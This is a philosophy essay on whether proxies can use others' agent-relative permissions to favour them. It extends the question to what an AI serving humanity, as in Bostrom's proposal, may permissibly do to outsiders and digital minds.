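The main objection he considers is that an agent-relative permission necessarily refers to its holder. The client's permission says that the client may favour the client. If we replace her with the bodyguard throughout, it says that he may favour himself, which does not help her. If we leave her in place, the permission seems not to apply to him, because it concerns what she may do.

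Bazargan-Forward replies by treating these permissions as a kind of right. Some rights let one person act while another person's interests remain the ones that count. For example, if an elderly man gives his niece power of attorney, she may sell his house, but the money is still his. Similarly, the client's permission could still concern her well-being even though the bodyguard acts on it. He also argues that people have a right to vest their permissions in others.

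Suppose a person may give her own well-being five times the weight of anyone else's. Without a vested permission, the bodyguard must count his client as one person against two strangers, so he has to save the strangers. If she has vested her permission in him, he may count her as five and save her instead. He could also save her over five strangers, but not over six. He may still choose to save the strangers, because she has given him a permission, not a duty.

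If vesting resembles other transfers of rights, the bodyguard should have to meet four conditions:

1. His client has the permission in this situation. If she were standing safely on a pier and stood to lose only her watch, she could not let the strangers drown to save it, and neither could he.
2. She has given him the permission and has not withdrawn it.
3. He uses it for her benefit, and does not count some friend of his as five people instead.
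4. He does nothing that she could not permissibly have done herself.

These conditions may not be enough. The strangers can also call out to him, and if he acted for all three people, he would have to count ten against five and save the strangers. If he could choose whose request to accept, anyone who preferred to save the smaller number could accept a request from that group. To prevent this, vesting would have to require an earlier agreement or relationship. But then the relationship might explain why he may save her, and the vested permission might add nothing.

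### Whether there is anything to hand over

Whether a proxy can use someone else's permission depends partly on why people have it. If morality lets people give their own lives extra weight because self-sacrifice is so hard, that reason applies only to the client. Her bodyguard can row towards the strangers as easily as towards her. Her death would be just as bad for her if he made the choice, but an impartial rescuer already takes that into account, so it doesn't justify the extra weight.

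A permission based on authority over one's own interests seems easier to pass on, because people often let others exercise their authority. Lazar's proposal about owning one's interests suggests that the client has a say in how much her interests count. If so, she might ask the bodyguard to insist on them for her.

Muñoz's account is less favourable to vesting. If prerogatives come only from rights against oneself, we cannot assume that they pass between people as familiar rights do. On his account, the client also has nothing useful to hand over in this case, because if the bodyguard rows his own boat to the strangers, he takes nothing that belongs to her.

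### What the proxy owes the victim

Killing raises a further problem. Someone has tied Nora to the track in front of the trolley, and her signalman is at the switch. Assume, as before, that turning a trolley onto one person is permissible only if it saves at least five. If the fivefold weight Nora may give her own life counts against Leo's right not to be killed, she would be permitted to turn the trolley onto him if she could reach the switch. She can't reach it, so she asks the signalman to do it for her.

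Leo has not agreed to any of this. The signalman owes him a duty not to kill him, and ordinarily only Leo can release him from it. Even if Nora has no such duty here, that does not mean she can cancel the signalman's. Lending a car is different because the friend's duty not to take it is owed to the owner, who can waive it.

A defender of vesting could answer that authorisation sometimes changes what a proxy owes to a third person. For example, a passer-by may gently remove the hiker asleep in the farmer's field if the farmer asks, but not otherwise. But the hiker has no right to stay once the farmer wants him gone, whereas Leo still has a right not to be killed.

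The defender could also say that vesting need not remove Leo's right. If Nora's stake is important enough to override that right, the signalman could act on the same stake. This is the best reply, but it assumes that whatever overrides the right is a consideration others can act on with her consent. If it is only a special allowance for Nora, her consent gives the signalman nothing to weigh against Leo's life.

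The role of consent in ordinary defence does not show that Nora's consent could permit the signalman to kill. Parry (2017), in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, describes Angela, who unjustly attacks Vicky, and Rachel, who could defend Vicky. If Vicky competently refuses, it seems wrong for Rachel to step in. But Angela's liability already justifies the defence, and Vicky's consent only lets Rachel act on that justification. Nora's consent would have to provide the justification itself, because the signalman would be killing someone who is not liable.

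### Soldiers as proxies

Few philosophers seem to have responded directly to Bazargan-Forward, but the ethics of war has a similar dispute. In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, Lazar calls armed forces the executors of community members' associative duties. In *Authorization and The Morality of War*, he argues that a community's authorisation lets its members' reasons pass to those who fight for it. A war could then be proportionate if a democracy fought it with its citizens' authorisation, but disproportionate if an unauthorised group fought it.

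Lazar argues that these duties can justify killing. One may divert a meteor from five people even if it will kill a bystander, and one may save someone to whom one is specially related instead of five strangers. He infers that one may also divert the meteor from that person onto a bystander. If saving the loved one matters more than saving five, and saving five matters more than not killing one as a side effect, then saving the loved one must matter more than not killing the bystander.

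McMahan, in *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, doubts that considerations can be combined so neatly, because some of them may matter only when killing is one of the options. He also points out that diverting a meteor redirects an existing threat, while soldiers nearly always create new ones. He thinks the argument is plausible only for the closest relationships, such as parent and child, and a soldier almost never knows that he must kill an enemy to save his own child.

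This last objection is weaker if soldiers are executors, since a soldier may know that he is saving somebody's child. But the executor view then requires a parent's special reason to keep its full strength when a stranger acts on it. A villager in the path of the debris could ask why a vote in another country should make it permissible for that country's air force to kill her.

Parry describes a group of philosophers, the reductivists, who would agree with her. They hold that the same principles govern killing in war and killing by private individuals, and that acting for a group cannot give anyone a wider permission to harm. They usually also hold that only liability or the lesser evil can justify killing people without their consent, so Nora would have no permission to transfer. A reductivist who accepted prerogatives would still have to decide whether they can be transferred.

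Parry himself thinks that acting for someone else might sometimes widen a person's permission to harm, but for a different reason. He draws on Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when its subjects would follow the reasons that apply to them better by obeying it than by judging for themselves. If a commander is more reliable than his soldiers about when force is justified, a soldier may have to obey even some mistaken orders, though not clearly mistaken ones. This argument does not give the signalman a wider permission, because although Nora might judge distances along the track better than he does, that gives him no reason to count her life as five lives.

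### Serving several people at once

A proxy with many principals may acquire a permission that none of them has alone. Suppose five people are clinging to a wreck, and an unmanned lifeboat can go either to them or to a group of strangers. If one of the five controls the lifeboat, she may count herself as five people and the other four as one each. If a bodyguard controls it instead, and all five have given him their permissions, he may apparently count each of them as five.

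| Who controls the lifeboat | What the five people count as | Most strangers who may be left to drown |
|---|---|---|
| An impartial rescuer | 5 | 5 |
| One of the five, acting on her own permission | 9 | 9 |
| The bodyguard, with all five permissions | 25 | 25 |

The bodyguard could therefore leave 25 strangers to drown to save his five clients, although none of the clients could do the same. In this case the total may not be very alarming, because he would also leave 25 strangers to drown if he faced five separate choices, each between one client and five strangers. In each of those choices, the client could have saved herself instead of the five strangers.

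Adding up small benefits is much harder to defend. Suppose that killing one outsider would give each of 1,000 settlers a benefit worth a thousandth of a life, and that killing is justified only by a benefit worth at least five lives. The total benefit is one life, which is far too small. Each settler may count her own share at five times its value, but that is still only five thousandths of a life. Yet a proxy who added up all 1,000 weighted shares would reach exactly five lives, and would be permitted to kill the outsider.

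To prevent this, we could limit the proxy to what at least one principal could have done. The bodyguard could then leave at most nine strangers. The settlers' proxy could count one settler's share at five thousandths and the others at one thousandth each. That makes a total of 1.004 lives, so he could not kill. But the limit has to refer to the permissions people had before anyone vested theirs in someone else. Otherwise the four others on the wreck could vest their permissions in the woman at the controls, and she could count all five as 25. It would be strange if people could reduce what they owed to strangers just by appointing one another as proxies.

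Which principals have consented also matters. Parry describes ten kidnapped members of a religious group, eight of whom refuse violent rescue. He thinks a sniper may still rescue them for the sake of the two who want it, because a majority cannot decide whether other people's lives are defended. By the same reasoning, a majority could not vest the permissions of members who objected. If only two of the five people on the wreck had vested their permissions, the bodyguard could count those two as ten and the other three as three, for a total of 13.

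Refusing rescue altogether has a different effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case of Parry's in which an attacker is sawing through the cable of a lift with five people inside. A rescuer can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Suppose that saving five people justifies killing the bystander but saving four does not. If four of the five refuse rescue, Parry's principle excludes the benefit to them, and the rescuer may not throw the grenade to save the fifth. But if the fifth could authorise the rescuer to give her life five times its usual weight, even against the bystander's right, saving her alone would justify throwing it, and the others' refusal would not protect the bystander.

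### Refusing on someone else's behalf

Suppose a woman leaves $10,000 with a trustee, who learns that the money could save a stranger's life. The trustee may keep it in her account even though he would lose nothing by giving it to the stranger. The money is hers, and giving it away without her consent would ordinarily violate her right to it, so he does not need to rely on her permission to favour herself. She decides whether to help, but he might have a duty to tell her about the stranger, since she may want to.

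Ownership can matter even when the proxy has to act. If the bodyguard's boat belongs to his client, he could say that taking it to the strangers would deprive her of something she needs to survive. If the boat is his own, he needs a vested permission or some other special reason to refuse to rescue them. A proxy's refusal to help is therefore easier to justify than killing mainly when the strangers need something that belongs to the principal. A trustee who killed someone to increase the woman's savings could not justify it by pointing out that the savings are hers, because she did not own the victim's life.

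The trustee's position also has limits. If his client would be obliged to give up a small sum to save a drowning child, her property right may not protect that money, and he may have to spend it on the rescue. Parry similarly says that citizens with an enforceable duty to fund the protection of foreigners may have less say over how their government uses their taxes. He suggests that American Lend-Lease aid to the Allies might have been justifiable whether or not Americans supported it.

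This limit matters more when the trustee has many clients. Suppose he holds money for a million people and could save a stranger by taking one cent from each, again $10,000 in total. If he treated this as a single loss and gave it enough extra weight, he could refuse, as the man with $10,000 in savings may. But no client would lose more than a cent, and hardly anyone thinks a person may let someone die to avoid losing a cent. Adding up his clients' losses can therefore give a proxy an excuse that none of them would have, even when he only refuses to help.

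## What an AI that serves humanity may do to other beings

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes an AI designed to do whatever its clients would prefer, within moral limits. A bodyguard whose client permits him to let strangers drown may still choose to save them, but this AI would not have that freedom.

### Bostrom's proposal

Bostrom asks what goal people should give a machine that far surpasses them in almost every kind of thinking. One candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The machine would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" (Yudkowsky, quoted in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, 2024), but only where these idealised wishes agree. Another candidate is moral rightness, under which the machine works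 out what is objectively right and does it. Since that could turn out badly for humanity, Bostrom also considers a less demanding goal, moral permissibility, under which the machine would choose the morally permissible act that humanity's idealised wishes favour.

Outsiders might be safe under this goal if idealised humans would care about them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* argues, however, that people's moral disagreements do not all come from misunderstanding or too little time to think. If idealised humans disagreed about outsiders, their wishes would not clearly require the AI to spare outsiders, who would then have to rely on the moral limit.

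One could extrapolate the outsiders' wishes as well. In an online discussion of this part of the book, hosted by KatjaGrace (2015) in *Superintelligence 24*, one participant said it was not obvious whether to include only humans or also animals with enhanced minds and future minds that humans would value. Another suggested taking an average, but the first replied that someone would still have to choose the weights.

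Suppose instead that only human wishes count and that idealised humans care only about their own good. An AI has four ways to treat the outsiders on a metal-rich planet, with these results in units of well-being.

| What the AI does | Humanity | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the metals and helps the outsiders | 100 | 100 |
| Withholds its help | 110 | 60 |
| Displaces the outsiders | 115 | 40 |
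| Kills the outsiders | 116 | 0 |

If only the impartially best act is permissible, the AI shares. A no-harm prerogative with M at 10 lets it withhold help, because the outsiders lose 40 units, only four times the 10 that humanity gains. A pure-cost prerogative with the same M also lets it displace them, but not kill them, because killing rather than displacing them would cost them 40 more units and gain humanity only one. If M is 40 or more under the pure-cost prerogative, the AI kills them. In each case the AI does whatever most benefits humanity among the permissible acts, so the scope of the prerogative determines how the outsiders fare. A person might think one unit too little to kill for, but the AI would hold back only if idealised humanity thought so too.

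### The Milky Way preserve

Bostrom illustrates the danger of giving an AI the goal of moral rightness by supposing that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. On this view, an act is permissible only if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into hedonium, which Häggström (2021) defines in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* as the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Everyone would probably die, because human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure.

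Changing the goal to moral permissibility would not save them. Hedonistic utilitarianism includes no prerogative, so humanity's wishes could at most break ties.

Bostrom then suggests leaving a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still become hedonium, so only a tiny fraction of the pleasure would be lost. He is inclined to prefer this outcome but does not claim that morality permits it. He accepts that anyone who prefers it does not give absolute priority to acting permissibly, although he thinks the preference is "consistent with placing great weight on morality". The preserve is thus a compromise between morality and humanity's interests, but if morality included a strong enough prerogative, humans could keep the galaxy without departing from morality.

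Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, denies that someone who chose the preserve would be giving morality great weight. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so he thinks they are irrelevant to the choice. He imagines that the Milky Way could support 10²⁴ thriving beings as a preserve, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones as hedonium. The preserve would then prevent 10²¹ happy lives for each one it made possible, and he thinks choosing it would dwarf every other immoral act in the planet's history. He compares defending the preserve as a small fraction of the universe to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but he does not think this makes it moral.

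If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, Häggström seems to be right. Unless extra pleasure becomes less valuable as the total grows, a galaxy full of it is worth as much in a large universe as in a small one. But his comparison with murder is less convincing to anyone who distinguishes harming from refusing to help. The number of survivors never excuses a murder, but having already given a lot can excuse a person from giving more. Someone who has spent most of her fortune on saving strangers may usually keep the rest, even though the next stranger's life is worth as much as the first one's. Leaving the Milky Way as it is kills nobody, so it is more like refusing to help than like murder. A utilitarian would reply that failing to create a happy being can be as bad as killing one, so the disagreement is about whether hedonistic utilitarianism is true.

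In the online discussion, the participant diegocaleiro gave two other reasons for the preserve. He suggested that the universe may be infinite, in which case a finite amount of extra pleasure would make no difference, and that people may be more likely to build the machine correctly if they can expect to keep some resources. Another participant questioned the point about infinity, which seems to imply that no finite good deed matters. The point about incentives could persuade even a utilitarian to set aside resources for people, but only as much as they would insist on.

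It is unclear how much that would be. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, defend a similar division, in which people leave Earth and its surroundings for existing life and optimise the rest of the accessible universe, but they don't specify where the boundary should be. They note that only five interstellar probes have ever been launched, so life on Earth has done very little beyond the Solar System. They reject favouring humans merely for being human. They find a compelling case for the division, although they cannot definitively rule out the argument for optimising everything.

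The boundary matters especially for a prerogative, which depends on what humans would lose. People now alive need one star to survive, and the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion. Most of the humans who would benefit from the other stars do not exist yet. Someone who says that hedonium minds lose nothing by not being created has to say the same about these future humans. On that view, humanity's present stake in the galaxy is much smaller than Bostrom's description suggests.

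### Four variants

In Bostrom's example, the only beings who would miss out on account of the preserve are ones who would never exist. The example changes a great deal if outsiders exist. Suppose that humans keep the Solar System whatever happens, and that the AI is deciding whether to secure the rest of the galaxy for them in each of these situations:

1. Nobody else lives in the galaxy. If humans did not keep it, the AI would fill it with hedonium.
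2. Beings in a distant galaxy will die out unless the AI sends them energy from the Milky Way, which they cannot reach by themselves.
3. Beings already live around other stars in the Milky Way, and the AI would kill them to make room.
4. Beings live there who may one day rival humanity. There is a one-in-eight chance that they will eventually kill all eight billion humans, and the AI would kill them first.

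Suppose that in each of the last three variants, the humans now alive stand to lose the equivalent of one billion lives, and five billion outsiders will die if the AI puts humans first. (In the fourth variant, the humans' loss is one-eighth of eight billion.) Suppose also that M is 10 for both versions of Scheffler's prerogative, and that the AI can use whatever permission the humans have, although whether a proxy can do so is disputed.

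| Variant | Pure-cost prerogative | No-harm prerogative | Quong's selective view | Impartial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else lives in the galaxy | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong, if not creating happy beings counts as a loss |
| Distant beings need its energy | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |
| The AI kills beings who live there | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
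| The AI kills possible rivals | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

If the galaxy is empty, both of Scheffler's versions permit keeping it, since beings who never exist lose nothing. If the missing happiness counted as a loss, M would have to be about 10²¹ on Häggström's figures to permit this, and no plausible prerogative is that strong. Quong's view also permits keeping it, since nobody has a right to be created by the AI.

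A pure-cost prerogative permits the other three acts because the outsiders' loss is only five times the humans'. It would protect a civilisation of more than ten billion. It would also protect the five billion if the galaxy were worth less than 500 million lives to the humans now alive, which may well be the case if they need only one star. As in the rich uncle case, a prerogative that lets humans withhold energy when outsiders lose this much also lets them kill for the same gain.

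A no-harm prerogative avoids this result but leaves distant beings with little protection. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) notes that AIs with a morality of this kind, such as Kant's, would have a duty not to lie to humans or kill them, but would not necessarily care whether humans flourished. Humans who would find this protection inadequate for themselves have some reason to doubt that it is adequate for beings in another galaxy.

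The second variant also depends on the distant beings having no other way to get the energy. If their own ships were about to reach unclaimed stars and the AI got there first to shut them out, the AI would be acting like the settlers who fenced off the spring, and it would be much less clear whether the no-harm version permits this.

On Quong's view, clearing the inhabited stars is wrong because taking the inhabitants' place counts as using them. His view supports killing possible rivals no more than it supports the settlers who fear the outsiders' boats. It agrees with the no-harm prerogative in these four variants, but the two could disagree if a danger were already on its way. Suppose a dying star were about to kill eight billion humans, and the AI could save them only by deflecting the blast towards nine billion outsiders. Quong's reasoning about trolleys might permit deflecting it, but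 a no-harm prerogative would not, because more people would die.

The impartial view protects the existing outsiders only because they stand to lose more. If clearing the inhabited stars would save five billion humans and kill one billion outsiders, an AI that maximised well-being would have to clear them. On the hedonistic version of this view, it would have to convert both groups into hedonium.

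Milder measures against possible rivals could be acceptable on all four views. If the AI only kept the outsiders from leaving their own star systems, and each lost the equivalent of a fiftieth of a life, their total loss would equal 100 million lives, while humanity would avoid an expected loss of a billion. The restriction would be impartially best if nothing gentler worked, so a no-harm prerogative would allow it, and the ten-to-one ratio might meet even the stricter standard for a lesser-evil justification. But a very powerful AI could usually protect humans by other means, such as guarding the Solar System, so the more powerful it is, the harder it is to argue that restricting peaceful outsiders is necessary.

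### Refusing and harming at this scale

Most of these verdicts depend on a clear difference between harming outsiders and refusing to help them. In the discussion KatjaGrace hosted, a participant, rlsj, proposed that an AI should simply do no harm. Under this rule, the AI would not have to rescue anyone and could always avoid wrongdoing by doing nothing.

Another participant, Vaniver, objected that an AI able to foresee every consequence would find that almost everything it did would eventually harm someone, so it would have to weigh harms rather than avoid them all. He also doubted that people's sense of the difference between acts and omissions would suit an agent that designs whole systems. An engineer who leaves out a safety feature that would have prevented accidents has some responsibility for them, but not quite that of a murderer or a bystander.

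This does not eliminate the distinction, since Quinn and Woollard never claimed that it depends on whether someone moves. Suppose the AI has sent out millions of automatic probes to mine other stars, and one is about to take apart an inhabited planet. The AI could recall the probe but leaves it alone. On Quinn's account, if the AI wants the probe to mine the planet, the AI's agency is positive, like that of the rescuers who need their train to keep moving, so it cannot claim that it merely allowed the inhabitants to die.

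Vaniver's objection is harder to answer when no particular device causes the harm. If the AI allocated all the energy in a region that humans and outsiders shared, giving more to either group would leave less for the other. We would have to know what share already belonged to the outsiders to decide whether the AI was harming them or only declining to help. Woollard's theory needs an account of ownership to answer this, and people have hardly begun to develop one that covers stars.

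*Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, proposes a floor of constraints that even humanity's extrapolated wishes could not override. These constraints include accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, which the paper defends as preconditions for achieving almost any goal. Bostrom's moral limit is similar in structure but concerns what is permissible rather than what is useful. The paper's floor would stop an AI from deceiving outsiders to get their planet, but not from openly clearing the planet of its inhabitants if no law protected them. Outsiders would therefore still need a limit based on what the AI owes them.

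### Digital minds with stronger claims

The outsiders considered so far have roughly human needs. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers "super-beneficiaries", artificial minds that could benefit far more than humans from the same resources. Such minds might think thousands of times faster, feel more intense pleasure or copy themselves within minutes. Some might also be "super-patients", whose interests count for more than equally strong human interests because the minds have a higher moral status. Philosophers disagree about whether a higher moral status is possible, but super-beneficiaries would have very strong claims even if their status were equal to ours.

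In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which is 120 months of life in total. If M is 10, the human would have to give up the energy and die, and a no-harm prerogative with the same M gives the same result. To let the human keep the energy, M would have to be at least 120, and it would have to rise as digital minds became more efficient. A prerogative based on authority over what is one's own seems to protect the human better, since their claim to the energy does not weaken when other minds can do more with it. But if pressing needs can override that authority, as Woollard believes, billions of digital minds at risk of deletion might have a strong claim to the energy.

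Shulman and Bostrom argue that people who reject utilitarianism cannot ignore the problem. If a state guaranteed everyone an equal basic income and digital minds multiplied until the budget ran out, each payment would fall below what a human needs to live. To prevent this, the state would have to give humans privileges or limit how fast digital minds may reproduce. They think the limits could be fair if we would accept the same rule for humans who could produce a baby every few minutes.

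They also consider the view that a species may favour its own members over outsiders with equal moral status, much as states favour their citizens. They warn that people have used similar ideas to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Favouring those who share our social lives would be less arbitrary, but it might rank a digital colleague above a human stranger on another continent.

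What an AI serving humanity may do to super-beneficiaries depends heavily on whether they already exist. Before they exist, declining to create them is easy to justify on many views, and Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar's argument that humans have a reason not to create beings whose claims would override their own. Once they exist, a simple utilitarian would give them everything, even if humanity died out. An AI that chose whatever permissible course was best for humanity would therefore tend to prevent such minds from being created, which an impartial view might count as an enormous loss.

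### When the AI is unsure which view is right

Under Bostrom's proposal, the machine works out what is permissible, and it might remain unsure. Suppose it assigns a probability of 40 per cent to the pure-cost prerogative, 20 per cent to the no-harm version, 15 per cent to Quong's view and 25 per cent to an impartial view that counts missing happy lives as a loss.

If the AI acted on the most likely view, it would kill the inhabitants in the third and fourth variants, despite a 60 per cent chance that killing them was wrong. If it did only what every view permitted, it would leave them alone, but it would also have to give up the empty galaxy and send energy to the distant beings, because the impartial view requires both. Even a small chance that the impartial view was correct would deprive humans of every prerogative, including the permission not to help.

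A third approach is to weigh how serious each mistake would be. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and the rest to humans. They estimate that the last option would be about 99.99 per cent as good as possible for a total utilitarian, and perhaps more than 90 per cent from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds could make even a tiny share of the universe's resources enormously valuable. If the AI scored each view's best option as 1 and its worst as 0, and considered the two views equally likely to be right, the split would score about 0.95, while giving everything to one group would score about 0.5.

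Those scores depend on giving each view the same scale. If the AI counted expected lives instead, a 1 per cent chance that hedonistic utilitarianism was right would contribute 10⁴³ lives in favour of converting the Milky Way, against at most 10²⁴ for keeping it. Shulman and Bostrom note that different ways of handling moral uncertainty can favour either result, and they find it more plausible to set something aside for humans. Putting the views on a common scale would answer part of Häggström's objection, because fractions would then measure how fully the outcome satisfied each view. But it would not show that the common scale was correct, and a utilitarian has no obvious reason to accept it.

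Dividing the universe also works only when each side can tolerate what the other does with its share. A participant in the online discussion gave the example of a morality that values noble struggle. A galaxy run according to that morality might contain so much suffering that someone who cared only about reducing suffering would object to it wherever it was.

The size of the fraction is an even weaker defence when the AI would have to kill someone. Suppose it left 99.99 per cent of the inhabited stars alone and killed the inhabitants of the rest to make room for humans. Those it killed would have the same complaint as before, and Häggström's comparison with murder would be fair. An AI that gave substantial credence to constraints would have to treat these killings differently from a decision about how to share unclaimed resources.

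A permission need not be used, which also matters when the AI doubts whether humans have one. If the AI spares the inhabited stars when clearing them was permissible, humanity loses some benefits but the AI has wronged no outsiders. If it clears them wrongly, it has killed billions of people. So it seems reasonable to require much more confidence before harming outsiders than before refusing to help them. But being cautious does not always mean sparing outsiders. In Bostrom's original example, giving up the preserve would mean killing every human, and humans have the same rights against being killed as anyone else.

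If Darwall is right that nothing settles how strong the prerogative is, the AI cannot discover through further research whether M is 10 or 50. Häggström, who is inclined to think there is no objective morality, suggests that people could instruct the AI to shut down or do something harmless if it finds none. A less drastic rule for borderline cases would let the AI use a permission against outsiders only when every reasonable value of M allowed it.

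In the meantime, the AI could keep the empty parts of the galaxy unused and decide later whether to fill them with humans, hedonium or something else. It could also leave the inhabited stars alone, because it could never bring the inhabitants back. But the distant beings who need energy cannot wait until the philosophical questions are settled, so a long enough delay would amount to refusing to help them.
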